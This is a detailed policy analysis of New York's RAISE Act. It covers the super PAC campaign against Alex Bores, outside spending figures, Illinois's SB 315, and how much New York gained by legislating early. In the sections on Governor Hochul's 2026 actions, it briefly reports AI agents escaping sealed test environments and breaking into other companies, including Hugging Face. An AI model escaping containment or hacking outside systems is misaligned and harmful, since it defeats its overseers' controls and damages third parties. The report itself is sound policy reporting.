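These shares add up to 10, but they depend on whom one counts as a contributor. If we add Hochul and assume that no law would pass without her signature, averaging over the six possible orders gives New York's advocates 4 points, California's authors 1.5 and Hochul 4.5. She gets the largest share, although she weakened the bill, because the method gives credit for being able to block it. Someone deciding whether to fund a future campaign should therefore use the simpler figure, the difference the campaign would make given what everyone else is likely to do. Shares are useful for checking that claims about the past do not add up to more than the result.

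Encode could also count the same benefit twice, because it worked in both states. In the earlier example, SB 53 supplied 8 of New Yorkers' 10 points of protection and New York's law added 2. An organisation that claimed 8 points for California and 10 for New York would report 18 points, although New Yorkers received only 10.

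## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind the American Innovators Network, also helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The other founding donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Perplexity, an AI search company. They announced more than $100 million in funding, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. NOTUS found $50.3 million, about half that amount, in the group's filing for 2025. Nearly all of it came from Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million.

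Leading the Future funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic contests, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and chose Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake adviser, to help run the new group. Crypto super PACs spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Leading the Future's backers hoped for a Congress equally friendly to the AI industry.

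On 20 October 2025 Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers much of central Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary decides who holds the seat. Bores raised $1.2 million in his first 24 hours, according to *Alex Bores*, a page by 314 Action, which supports him. On 16 November a caller told him that Leading the Future had made him its main target. Three weeks later the group pledged at least $10 million against him, he recalled in the essay *Alex Bores* (2026).

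The first advertisement ran in the week of 8 December, the same week Hochul sent the legislature her redline. Lapowsky reported that it attacked the RAISE Act for "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Later advertisements focused on Bores's old job at Palantir instead of his record on AI safety, according to a supporter's appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir, and Bores says he left the company over its immigration work. The change suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

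### What each side spent

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and other groups spent about $19 million supporting him. Published totals differ mainly because reporters counted on different days and included different groups. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) gives the most exact figure for the attacks, $8.16 million, tallied from federal filings. Bores said on primary night that his opponents had spent over $10 million, which matches what they pledged but exceeds the spending they reported.

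The groups supporting Bores began spending later than the groups attacking him, but then outspent them. The table combines figures from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 14 February; Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026); Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*; and Rogelberg's total for the supporters.

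| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | At least $0.45 million |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Final | $8.16 million | About $19 million |

About $13 million of the supporters' money came from Public First, a network of super PACs that favours AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. A separate count gives the same answer. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, and

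$21.3 million − $8.16 million ≈ $13.1 million

The remaining $6 million or so came from smaller groups. By 4 June You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million and Dream NYC about $580,000. Guardrails Alliance bought its first advertisements for Bores on 18 June, five days before the vote (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million, some of which may have passed through one of these groups.

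Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) gave a lower total for AI groups on both sides, roughly $20 million, on the night of the primary. WYSU (2026) gave a higher one, more than $29 million, for AI and technology groups together. Neither includes the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent promoting Micah Lasher. Adding that to the attacks on Bores changes the picture of the race:

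$8.16 million + $10 million ≈ $18 million

Outside groups therefore spent about as much helping Bores as they spent attacking him or promoting his main rival.

#### How much of the money was Anthropic's

Leading the Future said that Anthropic was buying Bores a seat. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, and had given nothing more by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the network, told Newsday (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's gift. A spokesman said Anthropic had restricted the money to educating the public about AI policy, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

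The restriction matters less than it sounds, because money reserved for education frees other money for elections. Some Anthropic employees also gave their own money, and one of them supplied $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). But employees of other companies gave to Bores's campaign too. People at OpenAI, whose president was paying for the attacks, made 21 contributions worth $57,500. Anthropic can fairly be called a large backer of Bores's allies, but no published filing shows how much of the $19 million was originally its money.

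### A loss with too many causes

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. A week later, West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) reported 34% for Bores, so the margin was four or five points. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, came third with 10.8%.

NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Nadler, who wanted Lasher to succeed him, and Hochul, Bloomberg and most of the local party establishment supported him. Unions were Bores's strongest organised supporters. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* pointed out before the vote that Bores could lose simply because voters preferred a Kennedy or a policy wonk. Rogelberg reported that Lasher had been expected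 to win.

Each side's account of the result suits its own purposes. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin noticed that the group did not celebrate, and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." When Axios asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Before the vote, Carson had told Newsday that Lasher was also very good on AI and said, "We win either way." Carson had reason to say this because his candidate might lose, but Lasher had supported the RAISE Act.

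Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had asked Hochul to veto the act, told Rogelberg that neither side got what it wanted. Leading the Future failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of it. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, thought it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

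#### Pricing a percentage point

Eric Neyman, whose appeal for donations to Bores also described how the RAISE Act came to a vote, gave Bores a 20% chance of winning when Bores announced his candidacy in October 2025. Neyman estimated that about $85,000 donated that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

Neyman began with a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, and assumed that $300 of advertising would win him one more vote. At that price, $300,000 would reverse all those narrow defeats, so each percentage point would cost

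$300,000 ÷ 1.6 = $187,500

Early donations are worth more because a strong start attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Neyman valued launch-day money at 2.5 times money given in 2026, which cut the price to $75,000. Allowing 10% for the chance that a well-funded campaign would provoke more spending by the super PAC raises the price to about $83,000, close to Neyman's figure. Neyman was only 50% confident that the true figure lay between $40,000 and $170,000.

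By April 2026 Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%. He thought the attacks had helped Bores, because reporters kept writing about why AI billionaires wanted to stop him. But each further dollar now achieved less, because outside groups had spent far more than Neyman expected. A $3,500 donation would win about five votes, or $700 a vote, and add a little over 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chance. That is roughly $350,000 per percentage point, four times the October cost.

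This method suits someone deciding whether to give $3,500, but it can't explain the result. At $700 a vote, the attacks would have taken about 11,700 votes from Bores, the Bloomberg-backed group would have won Lasher about 14,300, and Bores's supporters would have won him about 27,100. Each figure is probably larger than the margin, so each spender could claim to have decided the outcome. The real price of a vote must have been much higher by June, since most of the money arrived when voters had already seen many advertisements.

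Each side's spending also depended on the other's. Larsen told Newsday that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates", and Carson's network exists to counter Leading the Future. Without the attacks, Bores would have lacked much of his outside support and most of his national press coverage, and would have been a little-known assemblyman running against both a Kennedy and Nadler's chosen successor. The attacks probably helped him more than they hurt him, though the polls are too poor to settle it. In March, a Public First poll had him leading with 20%, while a Leading the Future poll had him at 11%, twelve points behind Schlossberg.

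### Whether the campaign frightened Hochul

The argument that Leading the Future changed the law is based on timing. The $10 million pledge, the first advertisement and the redline all came within about a week. Lapowsky noted that the advertisement appeared many months before the primary, an odd time to start if the group only wanted to reach voters, and suggested that it may have been aimed partly at Hochul. One person who had read the redline guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

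The dates only loosely fit this guess. By Bores's account, the pledge came around 7 December, and Hochul sent the redline on 9 December. Her staff could have pasted in California's text in two days, but a governor's office does not usually decide to replace a whole bill that quickly. If she decided in November, only the announcement that Bores was the first target could have influenced her. She had complained about conflicting state rules even earlier, before Bores was a candidate for Congress.

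Most of the campaign's spending came too late to affect the RAISE Act. Hochul and the sponsors settled the text by 19 December, and by mid-February Think Big had reported spending only $1.2 million of its eventual $8 million on the race. Fear of what the group might spend could still have influenced the law.

It is unclear from Hochul's conduct after the redline whether she feared Leading the Future. She made her concessions to the sponsors after the first advertisement, which suggests she did not. But Newsday reported that the super PAC went along with the amended law, so it may not have punished her for those concessions. Her refusal to restore the release ban could reflect either fear of the super PAC or agreement with the industry's local lobbyists.

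Some of the super PAC's donors had other ways to reach Hochul. Ron Conway, who reportedly helped raise money for her, gave Think Big $500,000 in the last weeks of 2025. Without Leading the Future, Conway could still have held fundraisers, and the American Innovators Network would still have bought its advertisements against the bill. Hochul already knew about the hostility that the campaign against Bores also showed.

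There is perhaps a 10% chance that New York's law would have been noticeably stronger without the super PAC's campaign. That estimate allows for the possibility that the campaign scared Hochul, who was facing re-election and had seen what a crypto super PAC did to Brown. If it did, the fear did not last, since she raised the idea of an AI kill switch weeks before her own election.

### What other legislators learned

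Leading the Future's founders hoped that other politicians would see what happened to Bores and keep quiet about AI. This strategy could work even if the attacks cost him no votes. As Neyman explained, Bores was an underdog, so the group could expect to take public credit for a defeat that was likely anyway. Think Big's filings are consistent with this strategy. Think Big opposed only Bores, who accounted for 43% of its $18.79 million in election spending, and supported sixteen other Democrats.

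Deterrence is hard to detect because its main effect is that legislators don't introduce bills. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. Neyman reported in April that friends working on AI policy in Washington thought the intimidation was succeeding. Both accounts are secondhand, and both men wanted readers to see Bores's race as urgent. The accounts are still evidence, since people in Washington would be among the first to notice a colleague avoiding the subject.

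The public record has more examples of legislators defying the super PACs than of legislators going quiet. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, came under White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the super PACs' money, won his state Senate race the day Bores lost, and told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy. Lasher said in his victory speech that he "won’t be taking my cues from either" of the two big AI companies. In New York, Gounardes and Jordan Wright went ahead with the RAISE Act 2.0, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law.

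None of these politicians had faced what Bores faced. Lasher supported the RAISE Act but was not its main sponsor, and no AI group spent heavily against him. Fiefia's case is closer, but it is a single state contest in another party. People who speak out are also easier to count than people who decide not to, so defiance tends to look more common than it is.

After June, a legislator would have seen that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and that other groups spent more than twice as much in response. Carson told NOTUS that his network was meant to reassure candidates that a "Death Star" would not destroy them for raising the subject. A week after Bores lost, Public First Action promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", Axios reported. The promise is less reassuring to an obscure state legislator, because no group can afford $19 million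 for everyone who sponsors a bill.

The November elections weakened the threat further. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the AI super PACs changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny reported from the same analysis that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future's network still had $34 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that AI and crypto groups together were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

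Public First claimed too much, just as Leading the Future would have if it had claimed credit for Bores's defeat. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats in some important races, and that anger is mostly about electricity, water and land. Still, incumbents had less reason to fear the industry's money after these results than after the crypto groups' wins in 2024.

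### Backlash as a cost of safety advocacy

Kovacevich blamed supporters of AI laws for the contest. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in legislation and that otherwise "I don’t think any of this would have happened necessarily". His own group opposed these laws, which gave him a reason to make this claim. The timing also complicates it, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after the super PAC launched. If he is right, the super PAC was responding to Anthropic's earlier work, such as its qualified support for SB 1047 in 2024, or to the bills themselves.

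How much of this counts against the safety movement depends on the baseline. Under baseline 1, Bores still writes the bill without Encode, so the super PAC probably still targets him. Under baseline 2, New York has no such bill, so Leading the Future looks for another first target. Under baseline 3, no state has a serious frontier bill for investors to fear, so the super PAC might not exist, although Andreessen Horowitz had other reasons to want influence in Congress.

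The most serious possible cost is a federal law that overrides the states, which is what Leading the Future wants. In the earlier example, California's law gave New Yorkers 8 points of protection a year and New York's added 2. If both lasted ten years, together they would be worth 100 points and California's alone 80. If passing New York's law provoked a campaign that raised the chance of an immediate federal override from zero to 20%, the two laws would be worth

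0.8 × 100 = 80 points

If Congress cancelled New York's law, New Yorkers would be no better off than if their state had done nothing. The loss would be larger if one counted people in other states whose laws Congress had also cancelled.

So far nothing suggests that New York's law raised the risk by that much. Congress twice refused to block state AI laws in 2025, and the candidates the super PACs backed did badly in 2026. President Trump's order against state laws came before Hochul signed the act, so her signature did not provoke it. The investors also had several states to worry about by the summer of 2025, and they would probably have campaigned for a federal override even if New York's bill had died in committee.

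The primary did the movement smaller but more visible harm. Bores's rivals attacked him over his supporters' money. At a debate, Schlossberg described the race as "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and said it had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. This made a law about mass-casualty harm sound like a commercial dispute, and later bills that Anthropic supports could be described the same way. Only 12% of Bores's donations came from the district, according to City & State (2026), although the $260,000 he had raised there by the start of the year was in line with his main rivals.

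The campaign against Bores got the movement more attention for AI than a state assemblyman could have bought. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That attention did not necessarily make AI a priority for voters. Rogelberg cited a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Party leaders may have noticed more than voters did. By September 2026 Bores was trying to get Democrats to agree on a position on AI, and he told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that even the questions were "up for grabs".

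## Whether New York would have legislated later anyway

If no RAISE Act had reached Hochul in December 2025, New York could still have enacted a frontier AI law by the end of 2026, because it could have copied California's SB 53, and some large AI companies wanted more states to do so. The odds depend on why the bill hadn't reached her. If the Assembly had run out of time in June 2025, as it did with the deepfake bill, Bores and Gounardes could have tried again the next year and cited California's law. Under baseline 2, with no sponsor who feared catastrophe, someone else would first have had to take up the subject.

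New York's legislative session normally ends in June, so a law enacted by the end of 2026 would have had to pass by then, either as a separate bill or in the budget that Hochul negotiates each spring. Reports of AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems began to alarm state officials only in July, so without a special session those incidents could not have led to a New York law before 2027.

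### Illinois's second attempt

Illinois is the closest recorded example of what might have happened in New York if the bill had failed the first time. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, filed a frontier AI bill on 7 February 2025, a month before Bores introduced his. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025), the bill would have made developers publish a safety plan, issue a risk report every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. A House committee approved it 7 to 4 in March, but the full House never voted on it, and it went back to the Rules Committee in April.

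Didech tried again in 2026 with Senator Mary Edly-Allen, and their second bill, SB 315, became law less than eight weeks after its AI version appeared. The bill began in January 2025 as an amendment to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert, and legislators later replaced its contents. The AI version appeared on 13 May 2026, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 eight days later, and the House then passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

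Between the two attempts, California and New York passed their laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that SB 315 would regulate, came to support the idea and testified for the bill. The law firm Akerman cited an interview in which OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. If OpenAI wanted matching laws in several large states, its lobbyists might have brought a copy of SB 53 to Albany in 2026 even if no legislator had asked for one. But OpenAI may have settled on this strategy only after seeing a second large state follow California.

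The origins of the text of Illinois's SB 315 are better documented than those of the RAISE Act. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, wrote that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". The May amendments reflected requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Secure AI (the safety group that had co-sponsored SB 53) and Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate.

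The sponsors' stated aim was also to prevent catastrophe. Edly-Allen said the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, and Didech spoke of "the most catastrophic risks". Public statements are only moderate evidence of motive, but nothing suggests a different one, so both sponsors probably count as safety-motivated. Illinois therefore provides little evidence about baseline 2, though it does show what a persistent sponsor can do in a second year.

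#### What Illinois took from New York

Illinois took some of its terms from New York's final law rather than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, mirror New York's. Illinois also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The May amendments added ownership disclosure statements and fees on developers, neither of which is in California's SB 53.

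Illinois's yearly audits came from Didech's own 2025 bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasted Illinois with New York, which it said had passed an audit requirement and then stripped it out. New York's legislature never passed one, since Bores had removed the audits three days before the vote. The Illinois auditors check only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good.

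Illinois would probably have passed a frontier AI law without New York's example (perhaps a 75% chance), because it had a determined sponsor, California's law as a model and industry support. The law would have been somewhat weaker, with California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents and a single $1 million cap on penalties, unless the sponsors had proposed stronger terms.

The RAISE Act's final text also became the limit that one of its opponents wanted Illinois to stay within. Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, complained to Schweikert that the audits broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". Six months earlier, his group had asked Hochul to veto the act.

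### States that passed nothing

By the American Enterprise Institute's count, only New York and Illinois had followed California in enacting frontier AI laws by late October 2026. In both states, a legislator had written a frontier bill before California's SB 53 became law.

Introducing a bill early did not guarantee a law. Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan had introduced frontier AI bills by 2025, and neither state has enacted one. Massachusetts is the better match for New York, because Democrats control its legislature and it has a large technology sector. The most likely reason its bill failed is that legislative leaders had limited time and voters were not asking for it. The same would have been true in Albany if Bores had not pressed the leaders for a vote. But a Democratic sponsor in New York would have had less to fear from the White House than Doug Fiefia did in Utah.

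Virginia and Connecticut took a smaller step, telling state agencies to study whether independent checks on AI developers were feasible, according to Akerman. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged Illinois to do the same, arguing that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators. A busy legislature can easily agree to a study, so under baseline 2 New York might well have ordered one.

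This evidence covers a single legislative season, which is a short time for a new kind of law to spread. New York also differs from most states. It is large, its governor likes to be seen regulating technology, and the companies that wanted a national standard had more reason to care about it than about a small state such as Vermont. The record is still evidence against the idea that SB 53 would have spread to New York by itself.

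### What Hochul did in 2026

Hochul's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that New York would have acted eventually. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called her September announcement a "significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act the previous December. But some of her moves were possible only because the act existed, and the table separates these from the rest.

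| Date in 2026 | What Hochul did | Possible without the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Announced DIGIT, the new oversight office, and an AI testing centre at Binghamton | The centre, yes. The office, only without its powers |
| July | Halted construction of large data centres for a year | Yes |
| 21 September | Named DIGIT's first full-time employee and said the state could look at a kill switch | The kill switch, yes |
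| 28 October | Signed limits on children's chatbots | Yes |
| 10 November | Opened the registration portal and launched the centre | The centre, yes |
| 23 November | Veto of a bill requiring warnings that AI output may be wrong reported | Yes |
| 24 November | Signed a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots, and said AI would be a key topic of her next State of the State address | Yes |

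Accounts of the office's origin differ slightly. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) traced it to Hochul's State of the State address in January, but Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* had already reported in December that the act set one up. Hochul could have opened an office on her own authority, but it would have had no fees from developers, no right to their reports and little to do.

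The testing centre depended on the act much less. Chip Dispatch reported that $55 million in donations and capital funding paid for it, and Hochul had already backed other university computing projects. Only the centre's work with DIGIT, reviewing companies' safety plans, depends on the law.

Hochul also did not need the act to think of a kill switch. Spangler noted that Newsom had recently proposed one in California, and that two members of Congress, one from each party, had put forward a bill with the same idea in July. Bores had left the idea out of his bill, but by September 2026 two governors were publicly discussing it.

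#### The break-ins as a cause

The incidents seem to have changed what officials were willing to say. Agents from several companies had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other firms, which Spangler listed as background to Hochul's announcement. Hochul, who in 2025 had complained about the burden of conflicting state rules, now accused Trump of an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" for leaving AI alone.

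An election was also six weeks away, and attacking Trump helps a Democrat politically in New York. The July order on data centres had little to do with rogue agents. But a governor who only wanted to look tough on AI could have limited herself to chatbots and toys. She also talked about shutting down dangerous models, which few voters had asked for.

So far the incidents have led only to proposals. Illinois legislators did pass SB 315, but in May, before the break-ins became public. In New York, Gounardes and Jordan Wright have proposed a RAISE Act 2.0 that would require independent, state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). BKReader reported that the bill's penalties would reach $1 million a day for a first violation. Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reported another new bill that would build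 on the state's safeguards. Both bills build on a law that would not exist in the counterfactual. They show that legislators find it easy to add to an existing law, but are weaker evidence of whether the same people would have written the first one.

The bills that legislators passed in 2026 dealt with more immediate problems than frontier models. In October, Senator Kristen Gonzalez's *New York still needs more AI regulation* (2026) urged Hochul to sign measures on chatbots and data centres. These bills are weak evidence that the state would not have regulated frontier models later, because a legislator who cared about those models in 2026 could reasonably think the state had already dealt with them.

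Hochul vetoed a bill requiring AI accuracy warnings because the warnings might have breached federal free-speech protections, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. A governor with that worry would have preferred a text that another state was already enforcing without trouble.

### The sponsors' joint statement

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the three state laws jointly called on the frontier laboratories to agree at once on a way to slow development until safety research caught up, with outsiders checking that they kept to it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The other signatories were Didech, Edly-Allen and Scott Wiener. The five described theirs as the "three strongest" state laws of the kind, though only three existed at the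 time.

The statement shows that the sponsors work together, which is some evidence that legislators in one state can help those in another. It does not mention any law having depended on another. Scott Wiener's office went further in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, writing that New York had "built on SB 53". That is true of the final law but not of Bores's own bill, which came before SB 53.

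The laws' own sponsors wrote that coordinated slowing was "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, and that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Politicians seldom play down their main achievement, so this deserves weight. It suggests that the people who know the laws best do not expect publication and incident reports to stop a disaster alone. If they are right, having such a law a year sooner has little value.

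The statutes provide better evidence of mutual support. Each of the three lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has judged equivalent, as Davis Wright Tremaine explained. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits. To give companies a single set of rules without overriding the states, Congress has to match the states' requirements, and the pressure to do so grows with each large state that joins. Didech told reporters that such laws make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something".

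### How long New York would have waited

If a later New York law had allowed as much time as the RAISE Act did, it would have taken effect about a year after it was signed. A law in the spring 2026 budget could have taken effect in January 2027, on the same day as the RAISE Act. A bill signed in December 2026, or a provision in the 2027 budget, would have taken effect in January 2028. A bill that passed in June 2027 and that Hochul signed that December would have taken effect in January 2029.

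The figures below are rough judgements. The middle column assumes that Bores's bill failed in June 2025 and that he and Gounardes kept trying. The last column shows baseline 2, which assumes no safety-motivated sponsor or group in New York.

| Start of the law | Bores tries again | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, as happened | 5% | 5% |
| January 2028 | 65% | 25% |
| January 2029 | 15% | 25% |
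| Later or never | 15% | 45% |

New York would have had about a 65% chance of signing a frontier law by the end of 2026 with Bores (middle column) and about a 15% chance without him (last column). The first estimate is based mainly on Illinois, where one sponsor went from a stalled bill to a unanimous House vote in a little over a year. The second is based mainly on the states that could have copied SB 53 but didn't, adjusted upwards for Hochul's interest, OpenAI's strategy and the incidents. The likely delay is about one year with Bores and about two years without him, with a substantial chance of a much longer delay in the second case.

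The content of a later law would have depended on its date. In 2026 Hochul would have signed something very close to SB 53, since she turned to that text in December 2025. In 2027, after the break-ins and with Illinois's audits as a model, she might have accepted a first law that included audits or a kill switch.

The best argument that acting early had a drawback is that a modest law may lock in a low standard. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked in Schweikert's report whether modest state laws would do that or serve as a "springboard" for stronger ones. So far New York's law looks more like a springboard. WRFA reported that Hochul was exploring ways to build on the act, and Gounardes is trying to amend it. But neither has yet produced a second law, and Kudon's complaint in Illinois shows how an existing standard can become an argument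 against raising it.

### What the head start was worth

Being early had three separate effects, and an override by Congress would treat each of them differently.

New York gets its rules one to two years sooner. The gain is mostly small, because California already makes the same companies publish safety plans. The clearest addition is the 72-hour deadline, which will be the fastest in the country for about a year, until the same deadline takes effect in Illinois. Akerman reads the Illinois law's core duties as starting in January 2028.

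An override would shrink this benefit further. If L is the delay that New York avoided and T is the time between January 2027 and the day Congress suspends state laws, then

years gained = the smaller of L and T

If New York would otherwise have legislated two years later, and Congress overrode the RAISE Act after six months, the state would gain half a year. If New York would never have acted otherwise, the gain would last until an override, whenever it came. Congress could also achieve the same result without passing a bill. Colorado repealed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, after a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. Akerman thought political pressure might have led to the repeal even without the suit.

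The second effect is that an office is already staffed when something goes wrong. DIGIT was not ready in time for the 2026 incidents. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the law was not in force and the office had no full-time employee, though staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were preparing for it. Hochul named the first hire nine months after she signed the act. If the state had started only after the break-ins and passed a law in the May 2027 budget, the same pace would have put the first hire in February 2028, about seventeen months later than the actual one. If a bill had been signed in December 2027, the delay would have been two years.

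That is an advantage if the next serious incident comes in 2027 or early 2028. It depends on the office being good at its job, which nobody can judge yet. Congress could take away DIGIT's reports and the fees that fund it, but New York would still have the people who had learned to read safety plans. Hochul would have to find their salaries elsewhere. The state would also keep the Binghamton centre, which has separate funding.

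Of the RAISE Act's effects, its example to other states would be damaged least by a federal override, but it is also the hardest to measure. Illinois took its fines, reporting deadline and fees from New York, and may have found it easier to pass a bill that two large states had already tried. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national one, its drafters could borrow from the same template, and the deadline that Bores and Gounardes won back from Hochul might apply nationwide. If Congress instead passed the proposed three-year suspension without setting national rules, New York's example would be only a text that states could take up again in 2030.
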